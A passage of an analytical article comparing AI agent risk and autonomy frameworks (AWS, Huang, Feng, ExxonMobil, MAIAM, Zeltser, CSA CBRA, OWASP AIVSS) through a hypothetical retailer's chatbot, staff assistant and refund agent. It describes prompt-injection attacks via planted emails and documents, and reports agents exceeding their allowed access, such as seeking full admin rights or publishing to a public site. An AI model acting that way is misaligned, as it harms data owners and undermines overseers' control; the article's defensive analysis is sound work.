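Huang considers scores of 1 or 2 acceptable for most uses with standard controls. A score of 3 or 4 calls for closer monitoring, 6 for approval by the organisation's leaders, and 9 for a comprehensive security programme that includes AI-powered oversight of the agent.

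The fraud agent is in scope 1C. Huang would limit it to 100,000 queries an hour and raise an alert if it opened more than 50,000 customer records in one session. Those figures might suit a large bank, but at a shop with 40,000 customers, an attacker could take every record without setting off the alert.

Huang's scores also conflict with his text. He writes that being read-only makes the fraud agent "inherently lower risk" than a write agent in scope 2A, but the fraud agent scores 3 and the write agent 2. The scores seem closer to the truth, because an agent that can read every customer's payments unobserved could do more harm than one that changes a setting after someone approves it. But the formula doesn't account for the sensitivity of the data either, so an agent that monitored public weather reports in the same way would also score 3.

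### Does the grid grade the retailer's systems better?

The table compares the two schemes. It includes a version of C in which a clerk approves every refund and email, and the fixed chain that pays claims of up to $200 each night. The chain is in the write-only row because it has no access to the customer database, though this placement is a judgement.

| System | AWS scope | Huang's scope | Huang's score |
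|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping chatbot | 1 | 1A | 1 |
| B, staff assistant | 1 | 1A, or 1B if it chooses its own searches | 1 or 2 |
| C, refund agent | 4 | 3C | 9 |
| C with a clerk's approval | 2, though an email starts it | 3A | 3 |
| Refund chain | 4, though its steps are fixed | 2C | 6 |
| Huang's fraud agent | No clear scope | 1C | 3 |

Huang's grid fits the last three systems better than the ladder does. C with a clerk's approval doesn't quite fit Scope 2, because AWS expects a person to start systems in that scope. In the grid, it moves from high to low independence and keeps its read and write rights, so a reviewer can see exactly what the retailer changed.

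But the drop from 9 to 3 seems too large. Huang himself notes that people can approve malicious changes, and most testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through. The numbers 1 to 3 are also only ranks, so a score of 3 doesn't mean a third of the risk of a score of 9.

The grid doesn't restore the middle tier. A and B both stay in the band that needs only standard controls, because neither axis depends on whose data a system reads or whether outsiders can supply text to it. Huang lists data sensitivity among the factors to consider when choosing a scope but leaves it out of the score.

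A single scale can separate A from B if its lower levels depend on access. Comcast, the US telecommunications company, uses five agency levels. The lowest is a single model call with no tools or memory, and the second includes a staff chatbot that answers from internal documents. A would be near the lowest level, although it remembers the current conversation, and B would be on the second. However, Comcast expects second-level systems to have low-impact outcomes, which is doubtful for one that reads a customer database.

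So Huang's two criticisms need different remedies. Adding a second axis gives the fraud agent a place in the scheme. To separate B from A, a scheme has to account for what each system can read, which it could do with one axis or two.

### AWS's scopes in 2026

AWS does not appear to have replied to Huang. In July 2026, its *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* page still had the same four scopes and still called the first "No Agency". AWS's 2026 posts add detail about memory, logging and the line between Scopes 2 and 3, but they still rank systems on a single scale.

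AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* also describes a different set of tiers, in which an agent earns its permissions. Every new agent starts in a probation tier, where it can only read and list. Software scores its last 50 actions for accuracy, safety and other qualities. The agent moves up if its score stays high throughout that window, and moves down at once if its safety score falls too low. Agents in the top tier have full access, with review only afterwards.

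For C, this would be better than paying strangers from its first day. But a refund for a convincing false claim looks correct until someone discovers the fraud, so it might not lower C's score. Fifty such refunds at $200 each would cost $10,000, ten times the directors' limit. The lowest tier also allows reading, so B could start there with access to everything it might leak.

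## Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

In AWS's scopes, the range of an agent's actions and its independence always rise together. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats them as separate choices, and defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. An agent whose only tool is a calculator could run unsupervised all day, with high autonomy but little power to do harm. A developer can also give a very capable agent a low level of autonomy.

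### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role the user plays. To show that capability need not change between levels, they use the same agent at every level, with the same model and tools, and give it the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy.

| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | Control the design must include |
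|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and does the work | The user invokes or approves each action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then shares the tasks with the user | The user can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for the user's preferences and expertise | A way to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
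| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off | Approval of consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Plans, researches and writes the whole report | An emergency off switch |

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy measures, describes other scales that grade autonomy by how well the agent performs tasks or by the agent's own role. A reviewer can check the user's role more easily, because it depends on the design rather than on how capable the model is.

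Systems A and B are at level 1, since a person asks every question and decides what to do with the answer. System C is harder to place because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which for C is the customer who sends the email. A dishonest customer would approve their own refund, so the retailer has to put a clerk in the user's role. C is at level 4 if a clerk approves its refunds and at level 5 otherwise.

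### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate. The developer would give an outside body, such as a government agency or a non-profit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes.

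A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications (the model, prompts and tools) in one environment. The retailer would need to renew the certificate if it gave C a tool for editing customer records. The outside body could review minor changes faster.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and it is at level 5 if it reaches a chosen pass rate. Otherwise the tester helps a little more in each round, starting with simple approvals, until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level.

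This test partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate from autonomy. A badly made refund agent might fail when working alone and so get a low autonomy level, even though nothing stops it from paying people. For security, it would be better to check directly whether the agent can send a payment without anyone's approval.

### Capability as a ceiling

Feng and colleagues describe the levels but offer little help in choosing one. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related criticism, that their work gives no systematic account of the design measures that would move a system up or down a level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues provide a procedure for choosing in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a July 2026 proposal from the oil company ExxonMobil. They use one scale for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and another for what it may do (A1 to A5).

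| Level | What the agent can do (C) | Example of capability | What the agent may do (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Pattern recognition model | Perform one bounded task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Forecasting assistant | Recommend, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that people define | Data analysis agent | Carry out a workflow under supervision |
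| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Advanced coding agent | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step |
| 5 | Run a whole operation and adapt | Self-running supply chain | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand |

The reviewer assesses capability first. The result sets a ceiling, so a C4 agent can have at most A4. The reviewer then asks whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is too high, the reviewer repeats the assessment one level down. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

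Suppose the retailer has a coding agent that maintains its website. If told to make the checkout faster, the agent can plan the work, edit and test the code, and deploy the result, which makes it C4. At A4 it would also be allowed to change the live order database without asking, and the retailer decides this risk is unacceptable.

The reviewer therefore tries A3, where each action needs human approval, a way to reverse it, or some other mitigation. Zheng and colleagues count saving code to a source-control repository as reversible, so the agent can do that alone, but a developer has to approve the database change. If the retailer had nobody to supervise the agent, it could lower the agent's permission to A2, and the developer would make every change by hand. The agent's capability would still be C4, so the retailer could raise its permission later without reassessing its capability.

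Whether saving code is reversible in practice depends on what happens next. At some companies new code goes live automatically, so customers might encounter a fault before anyone undoes the change. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that GitHub's coding agent avoids part of this problem because it can save work to its own branch but can't push directly to the main one.

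ExxonMobil has applied the procedure to two of its own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is C4 but runs at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other advises engineers on oilfield equipment. It is C3 but runs at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice once the equipment is down a well. Both decisions seem sensible, though two examples from the company that wrote the procedure are a weak test of it.

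The procedure depends heavily on whether the risk is acceptable, which Zheng and colleagues determine with ExxonMobil's existing risk questionnaires. Another organisation has to use its own. Two companies could therefore agree fully on an agent's capability and still give it different permissions.

### Restricting who gets a system

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, respond to autonomy differently, with three tiers that determine who may obtain an AI system. Anyone could use a Tier 1 system for learning, even anonymously. Tier 2, for research and development, would involve registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use Tier 3.

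MAIAM grades a system on capability, autonomy, the domain where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four results decides the tier. The autonomy scale has five levels:

- **0:** The system only responds to prompts.
- **1:** It uses tools within one turn, with human confirmation.
- **2:** It carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
- **3:** It works for extended periods with authority over external actions.
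- **4:** It can acquire resources, start other agents or modify its own deployment.

Levels 3 and 4 on the autonomy scale push a system towards Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2. Zheng and colleagues would reduce an agent's permissions until the risk was acceptable, whereas Toh and Jain would restrict who could have the agent. Adding human checkpoints could bring an agent of modest capability down to level 2, but an agent built on a frontier model would stay in Tier 3 because of its capability.

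As built, C is at level 3, so MAIAM would push it towards the tier meant for work in defence and critical infrastructure. That seems excessive for a refund agent. The retailer also couldn't work out from the tier how to secure C.

### Separate grants for reading, sending and spending

A single autonomy level can hide large differences between an agent's actions. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) divides actions into five classes (Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete) and grants autonomy separately for each. The matrix is for security teams, but Zeltser says other departments can use it for their own agents, such as one that pays invoices.

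There are five levels. At L0 (Manual), a person does all the work. At L1 (Advisory), the AI recommends and a person acts. At L2 (Supervised), the AI acts after a person approves the action. At L3 (Conditional), it acts alone within set limits, and at L4 (Independent), it acts alone and a person audits it afterwards. In a summary for the training organisation SANS, Zeltser describes the step from L2 to L3 as the biggest jump in authority, because people no longer approve each action.

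Each workflow has one row in the matrix. The row records the levels, the accountable person, the point where someone can approve or undo an action, the remaining risk, and the events or date that will reopen the decision. If a row expires before anyone renews it, every grant above L2 drops to L2. A significant change of model should also reopen the decision, because the agent was granted its autonomy based on how it performed with the old model.

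Zeltser has a stricter rule for agents that read untrusted content. Any class of action whose mistakes would be damaging or hard to reverse should be at L2 or lower, or have tighter limits. The table applies this rule to C.

| Class | C as built | C if a clerk approves refunds | Under Zeltser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | L4, whole customer database | L4 | L4 may be acceptable if C can open only the order in question |
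| Write | L4, notes in its own memory | L4 | L2, or separate memory for each customer |
| Send | L4, to anyone | L4 | L2, or fixed replies to the claimant only |
| Spend | L3, up to $200 each time | L2 | L2, or a low limit on the total |

C has no Delete row because it deletes nothing. The table shows that requiring approval for refunds changes only one of C's powers. On Feng and colleagues' scale, C would drop from level 5 to level 4, and a reviewer might not notice that it could still email anything in the database to a stranger.

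Once a row's expiry date passes, the clerk has to approve everything C does, including every read. Zeltser intends this nuisance to make the accountable person renew the grant promptly. Until then, though, the clerk would face many routine requests, and people tend to stop reading those.

### Agents that get round their limits

A permission level accurately describes an agent only if something outside the agent enforces it. Anthropic describes two cases from its staff's use of its coding agent. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automatic check stopped it both times. Written instructions alone might not have, since the agent was trying to complete its task.

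Users also weaken the limits. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Anthropic's command-line tool had written rules that approve some commands in advance. Many of these rules approve any code in a language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A reviewer who saw that these users had approval switched on would overestimate their control over the agent.

Capability therefore still matters after an organisation sets a permission level. Suppose the retailer keeps both a C2 assistant and a C4 agent at A2, where they may only recommend. If someone has left a database password in a file that both can read, the C4 agent is much more likely to find it and work out how to use it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models exploited mistakes in the setup of the company's test environments, though they compromised no outside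 systems. A reviewer should record both the capability level and the permission level, and check which passwords and tools the agent can actually reach.

Zeltser advises lowering any grant that neither software nor a manual check can enforce. He adds that few of the products agents connect to can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run. The retailer's email system, for example, may be unable to hold C's replies for approval while letting it read messages freely. The matrix would then describe a control that doesn't exist.

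A request for approval can also look harmless even if earlier steps were harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send. The tool and recipient are allowed, and the filename looks ordinary. The user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

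### Do people approve by habit?

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that users may rubber-stamp requests at level 4. They also note that if an agent needs only a simple approval to complete a dangerous task, its risk is similar to that of a level 5 agent.

There is good evidence that people become careless with permission requests. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, so a request to pay money might also get more attention than a request to open a file.

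Some people approve bad requests because the prompt gives them too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, finds that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents damaging files. In 80 cases the user had let the agent's actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

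Hossain and colleagues tested how much improving the prompts helps. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% |
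| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the consequence statement over the log is uncertain, since the adjusted difference could plausibly be zero. Decisions took about twice as long as with the short description (33 seconds versus 16). These volunteers were probably more alert than a clerk would be, because half of their requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, did much worse.

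Granting permission separately for each kind of action doesn't solve this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

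The group with rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided on each action individually blocked about 60%. People with rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, which left most decisions until the agent was running. They approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the actions they covered.

Yan's comparison is imperfect because the participants were consumers setting rules for themselves, and Yan added some people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended. It is still a warning about Zeltser's matrix, because L2 amounts to "ask". The retailer will get more protection from deciding in advance that C can never email anyone except the claimant than from asking a clerk about each message.

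### Should approval lower C's tier?

The schemes give C different amounts of credit for a clerk who approves refunds but not emails.

| System | Feng's level | Zheng's levels | MAIAM autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping chatbot | 1 | C2, A2 | 0 |
| B, staff assistant | 1 | C2 or C3, A2 | 0 or 1 |
| C as built | 5 | C3, but acts as if it had A4 | 3 |
| C if a clerk approves refunds | 4 | C3, and A3 only if its emails are also under control | 2 or 3 |

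System C is rated C3 because it completes a task that people have defined, so its ceiling is A3. As built, it exceeds that ceiling because it pays strangers without supervision. Having a person approve refunds would not be enough to bring it down to A3, because it also sends emails, which nobody can take back. Systems A and B are both at A2, where the danger Zheng and colleagues have in mind is bad advice. But B can leak the customer database while only giving advice, so these scales are no better than AWS's at separating it from A.

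The case for lowering C's tier is that approval stops some attacks, and a team that adds it should get some credit. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people refused 45% of the unsafe requests even with the worst prompt. A clerk who handles ten claims a day and compares each with the original order might do much better.

But the retailer's directors don't want to lose more than $1,000 before someone notices. If an attacker sent 100 false claims for $200 each and the clerk approved 55% of them, the retailer would lose $11,000. At the best prompt's rate of 24%, it would still lose about $4,800. These rates come from other tasks and are only a rough guide, but the clerk would have to be far more accurate to meet the directors' limit. Lowering the tier would also mean less security review of a system that had just begun to depend on one person's attention.

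It is therefore safer to keep C in tier 3 and record the approval as a control. A retailer that wants to lower the tier anyway should at least have the payment system, rather than C, hold each refund until the clerk releases it. The retailer should also occasionally add false claims and count how many the clerk catches.

Approval is even weaker for email, where a single mistake can disclose a customer's records. If a clerk missed 24% of malicious messages, an attacker who made three independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of getting at least one through.

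## Scoring by formula: the Cloud Security Alliance's CBRA and OWASP's AIVSS

A company with fifty AI systems and a small review team needs to know which to examine first. Zeltser's matrix and ExxonMobil's two scales describe each system in some detail but don't rank the systems. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (November 2025) ranks them by multiplying four scores into one number. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) instead scores a single security flaw, and raises the score if the flaw is in a system with the traits of an agent.

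### CBRA's four factors

The Cloud Security Alliance starts from the worst that could happen if a system makes a mistake or someone misuses it. It takes this approach from the security of industrial equipment, on the reasoning that attackers' methods keep changing while the possible consequences of a failure stay much the same. The formula is:

System risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

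| Factor | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Convenience or nonessential analysis | Affects customers, staff or routine decisions, with a workable fallback | Revenue, safety, security or legal duties depend on it |
| Autonomy | Recommends, and cannot carry anything out | Takes limited actions under approvals, rate limits or policies | Chains tools, starts jobs or other agents, or adapts across sessions |
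| Permission | Narrow, read-only access to non-sensitive data | Targeted writing, or reading sensitive data with strong separation and detailed audit records | Writes to live systems, changes policies, moves data between security zones or impersonates users |
| Impact | Isolation, rate limits and easy reversal contain any one failure | No description | A failure spreads widely or quickly and is hard to reverse |

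Impact here means the impact radius. The reviewer scores it by considering how much data could leak or change, which other systems could stop working, what bad decisions the AI could make at scale, and whether it could corrupt knowledge that other systems share.

The Cloud Security Alliance wrote CBRA mainly for companies that buy AI from vendors, so some of the adjustments concern the vendor. For example, the permission score goes up if the vendor trains its models on the customer's data and down if the vendor's credentials expire quickly. Reviewers should write down the reason for each score and rescore the system when the contract is up for renewal or the system changes materially.

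### Scoring A, B and C

| System | Criticality | Autonomy | Permission | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, shopping chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, staff assistant | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| C, refund agent | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 |

The shop can trade without A, which reads nothing private and can't harm more than one shopper at a time. B matters more to the business, although staff could look up most answers by hand. B takes no actions, so its autonomy score is 1. Its permission score is 2 because it reads sensitive data, and its impact score is 3 because one planted email could make it leak customer records that nobody could get back.

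C also has a fallback, since clerks could process refunds. It gets 3 for autonomy because it uses tools in several systems without approval and remembers across sessions. Its permission score is 2 if the reviewer counts capped refunds as targeted writing. Its impact score is 3 because it could cause the same leak as B and a run of false payments.

Two of CBRA's factors depend on data, so it clearly separates B from A, which AWS's scopes and Huang's grid do not. It also sensibly ranks the medical-files assistant, which might score 2 × 1 × 2 × 3 = 12, above the meeting-room agent, which might score 1 × 2 × 2 × 1 = 4. The three-tier rule ranks the agent higher.

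Other readings of the scales are just as defensible. A affects customers, which could raise its criticality to 2 and its total to 2. B doesn't fully meet the criteria for a 2 on permission, because any employee can query the whole customer database and the audit records may have gaps. A 3 would raise its total to 18. The Cloud Security Alliance advises raising the criticality of systems that control payments, as C does, and a strict reviewer could say that C writes to a live system. Those changes would give C a 3 on every factor and a total of 81, the maximum. Two careful reviewers could therefore score C at 36 and 81, though both would still rank it above B.

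### A wrong total and no cut-offs

The Cloud Security Alliance works out only two scores. A tool that suggests marketing content gets 1 on every factor. An agent that can change access policies in a live system gets 3, 2, 3 and 3. Its paper gives the total as 48, but the correct product is 54. Four whole-number scores from 1 to 3 can't multiply to 48 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), because at least one would have to be 4 or higher.

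*Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance's announcement from two weeks earlier, gives the same figure, so it isn't a late printing error. The figure may come from a draft with a longer scale. The paper refers to a "five-point anchor scale" but shows only three points, and four scores from 1 to 5 can produce 48. A company needs to know which scale it is using before it compares totals with anyone else's. The maximum is 81 with three points and 625 with five, so a total of 48 would be high on the first scale and low on the second.

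The paper describes CBRA's three tiers (low, medium and high) in words but doesn't give the cutoff scores between them. Low-risk failures cause minor inconvenience that people can easily reverse. Medium-risk failures can do real harm or break rules, but are unlikely to be catastrophic or irreversible. High-risk failures can cause severe harm, such as injuries, massive financial losses or violations of fundamental rights.

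The paper's examples don't supply consistent cut-offs either. It rates a shop's support chatbot that issues refunds under preset rules as medium, because the company could correct a mistake. C, which does similar work with wider access, scores 36. The paper also rates a bank's chatbot for general questions as medium, and A, which is much like it, scores 1 or 2. If both ratings are right, the medium tier covers nearly everything from 2 to 36, and the low tier contains little besides the marketing tool.

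CBRA is also inconsistent about hiring. It lists a CV-screening tool as an example of medium risk, but later says it treats employment decisions as high risk, in line with the EU AI Act.

The Cloud Security Alliance gives an agent that sorts someone's inbox and drafts replies as an example of low risk, reasoning that the user would notice a bad draft. That is true of a mistake, but an attacker could use a planted email to make the agent leak other messages, perhaps through an image that loads when the user opens the draft. On CBRA's scales, an inbox full of private messages should get at least 2 for permission.

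The retailer would have to choose its own cut-offs. A three-point scale allows only 15 possible totals. If totals up to 4 were low risk, 5 to 24 medium and anything above 24 high, A, B and C would fall in the same tiers as under the three-tier rule. But this agreement would not independently support those placements if the retailer had chosen the cut-offs to produce it.

### The AI Controls Matrix

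The tier determines how much of the AI Controls Matrix a company applies. The matrix is the Cloud Security Alliance's catalogue of more than 240 control objectives in 18 domains, and it extends an older catalogue for cloud computing. The domains include familiar ones, such as identity management and incident response, and some specific to AI, such as model security.

A low-risk system gets basic controls. The company sets an acceptable-use policy, protects data, restricts who can use or alter the system, and runs simple tests on its output. A periodic management review can replace a formal audit, and the company may approve the system through a faster process.

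At medium risk, the company should apply most of the matrix, with more emphasis on testing, monitoring and transparency. It tests the model against attacks, logs what the system does, and prepares for incidents such as poisoned data. Systems that make decisions about people also need regular checks for bias. At high risk, every relevant control is mandatory. Executives oversee the system, independent auditors assess it at least once a year, and someone can override it or shut it down.

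The Cloud Security Alliance illustrates the difference with a company that applies 150 of the matrix's controls to a medium-risk system and all of them to a high-risk one, but it doesn't list the 150. An SP 800-53 baseline lists every control it includes. The Alliance is vague even about the matrix itself, writing that the incident management domain "likely addresses" procedures for AI incidents. A company can use the tiers to decide how much effort to spend, but it will have to pick most of the controls itself.

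B most needs permission checks before retrieval and a block on outside images. Both arguably belong to the basic data protection that the Cloud Security Alliance expects at every tier, so a retailer that mistakenly rated B as low risk could still catch the leak if it applied those protections carefully.

### What multiplying ranks assumes

Huang's grid multiplies two ranks, and CBRA multiplies four. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains why multiplying ranks has no mathematical basis, using the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification of scales. An ordinal scale, such as places in a race, shows only order. An interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, also has meaningful differences between values. Only a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, supports multiplication, because twice the number means twice the amount.

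CBRA's scores are ordinal. An impact score of 3 is worse than a 2, but nobody has measured how much worse. The numbers stand for low, medium and high, and another set of numbers in the same order would be just as valid.

The numbers chosen to stand for low, medium and high can change which system comes first. Suppose the retailer has a fourth system that scores 2 on every factor, a loyalty agent that adds points to customers' accounts within a weekly limit. The table changes only the numbers for low, medium and high and keeps every system's ranks the same.

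| System | Product with 1, 2, 3 | Product with 1, 2, 4 | Product with 1, 2, 5 | Sum with 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Loyalty agent | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| C | 36 | 64 | 100 | 10 |

With CBRA's labels, the retailer would review the loyalty agent before B. With 1, 2 and 4 the two tie, and with 1, 2 and 5 B comes first. The right order depends on how much worse it is to leak the customer database than to award some points wrongly. CBRA assumes the leak is one and a half times as bad, rather than several times, and doesn't explain why.

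A, B and C stay in the same order in every column because C scores at least as high as B on every factor, and B at least as high as A. Any increasing labels would give this order, and a reviewer could see it without multiplying the scores. Multiplying is only needed when one system scores higher than another on one factor and lower on a different one, and in those cases the ranking depends on the labels.

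The size of the gaps between scores is also arbitrary. C's risk score is three times B's if the retailer multiplies the ranks, but only 1.25 times B's if it adds them. Krisper notes that neither operation is correct for ordinal ranks.

Multiplication also exaggerates small changes near a boundary. The Cloud Security Alliance presents this as an advantage, because small improvements to limits and permissions can cut a company's total substantially. Suppose the retailer requires approval for C's refunds above $50. A reviewer might lower C's autonomy from 3 to 2, which would reduce its total from 36 to 24. An attacker could still send many claims for $50 or make C email customer records to a stranger. The score would fall by a third, but there is no reason to think the risk would fall by as much.

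The factors also overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance defines impact radius as the harm possible given the permissions and autonomy the company has granted, so a new tool can raise three of the four scores at once. Krisper warns that correlated factors distort a total, and that coarse ranks make the correlation hard to detect or correct.

These faults can put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example by the risk analyst Anthony Cox, based on a risk matrix from a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The matrix rates the first risk medium and the second high, although the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week. A reviewer could make the same mistake with C by looking at a single $200 refund and calling the impact small. The Cloud Security Alliance partly guards against this by asking what bad decisions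 the AI could make at scale.

### Leaving out likelihood

CBRA's four factors don't include likelihood, which is part of NIST's definition of risk. Leaving it out is reasonable because companies rarely have reliable figures for how often an attack on their AI would succeed. A worst-case score also doesn't fall just because a system has gone a year without an incident.

The drawback is that CBRA's score barely reflects who can attack a system. If B stopped reading customer email, outsiders would lose their easiest way to plant instructions, but B's total would stay at 12 unless the reviewer decided a leak was no longer plausible. If B instead stopped displaying outside images, its impact score might fall to 2 and its total to 8. Either change would break the lethal trifecta, so it is odd that they can affect the score differently.

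Krisper recommends estimating real quantities instead of ranks. The reviewer gives a plausible range for each input, a computer simulates many outcomes, and the company compares the chance of each size of loss with what it is willing to accept. Krisper's research group is developing a tool for this, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the objection to multiplying ranks doesn't depend on the tool.

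The retailer could probably do this for C's refunds, because it has records of past claims. If it expected 2 to 20 false claims a month and C paid $200 on each, the monthly loss would be $400 to $4,000. The directors can compare that range directly with their $1,000 limit, which they can't do with a score of 36. The retailer has no records of leaks through planted emails, so a simulation of those would mostly reproduce its own guesses. A sensible compromise is to estimate losses in dollars where there is data and use ranks for the rest.

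If a company does use CBRA, it should follow the Cloud Security Alliance's advice to keep the four scores beside the total. Twelve combinations of scores produce 12, and they need different fixes. B scores 12 with a 3 for impact, which suggests closing its exit path. An agent that tidies pages on the staff website might score 1, 3, 2 and 2, which suggests adding an approval step. The separate scores also show that B and C both have a 3 for impact, which the totals of 12 and 36 don't show. The ARC framework avoids this problem by basing the result on the highest score.

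### How AIVSS scores a flaw

CBRA can grade a system before anyone has found a flaw in it, while AIVSS can only score a specific flaw. Huang (2026) dates AIVSS version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

The starting point is the flaw's base score under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for software flaws, which runs from 0 to 10. A CVSS score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, what privileges it needs, and how much harm it does to the system and to others connected to it. OWASP then adds an uplift for agentic traits:

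Uplift = (10 − base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up ten traits, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated a working attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP's default is 0.97, because many attacks on agents are ordinary sentences that anyone can reuse. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong protection. Scores are Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0.

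The uplift exists because the same flaw does more damage in an agent. In OWASP's example, an attacker can do harm by exploiting a database flaw in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor.

### The same flaw in B and C

In an OWASP worked example relevant to the retailer, a disgruntled employee with high privileges plants false material in the document store of a public relations agent, which then leaks internal information. The base score is 5.8. It is raised by the severe corruption of the material the agent relies on, and lowered because the attack is difficult and needs an insider. B and C read the same internal documents, so one poisoned store would affect both. The table scores B and C on OWASP's ten traits.

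| Trait | What earns a full point | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without a person's approval | 0 | 1 |
| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 0 | 1 |
| Language | Ordinary language directly drives tools and plans | 0.5 | 1 |
| Context | Broad information drives its own decisions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Results vary widely, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 0.5 |
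| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
| Identity | Takes on other roles or accounts | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Alters its own tools or control flow, or runs code it has written | 0 | 0 |
| Factor sum | | 2.5 | 6 |

With the default multiplier and no mitigation, B's uplift is 4.2 × 0.25 × 0.97 = 1.02, which raises the flaw's score to 6.8 (Medium). C's uplift is 4.2 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.44, for a score of 8.2 (High). The difference seems fair, because the poisoned document can make C pay or email someone but can only make B give a bad answer or leak information.

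The difference in severity band would disappear, though, if B had half a point more on any trait. Its score would then be 7.0, and the flaw would be High in both systems. OWASP scores two traits more generously than the table does. It gives its public relations agent a full point for persistence because the poisoned store lasts from one session to the next, and another for self-modification because retrieval changes the agent's knowledge. Scored that way, B would get 7.4 and C 8.7. The self-modification point is hard to reconcile with OWASP's own criteria, which concern changes to an agent's prompts, settings, tools or code.

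The calculation also keeps the base score at 5.8 for both systems, to isolate the effect of the ten traits. OWASP tells reviewers setting the base score to consider every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools. C can reach the payment system, so a reviewer would probably give it a higher base score. C's tools would then count twice, once in the base score and once in the uplift.

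### When the uplift matters and when it doesn't

The uplift is a share of the distance between the base score and 10, so it is largest for minor flaws. The next table keeps the factor sums at 2.5 and 6 and uses three base scores from OWASP's examples.

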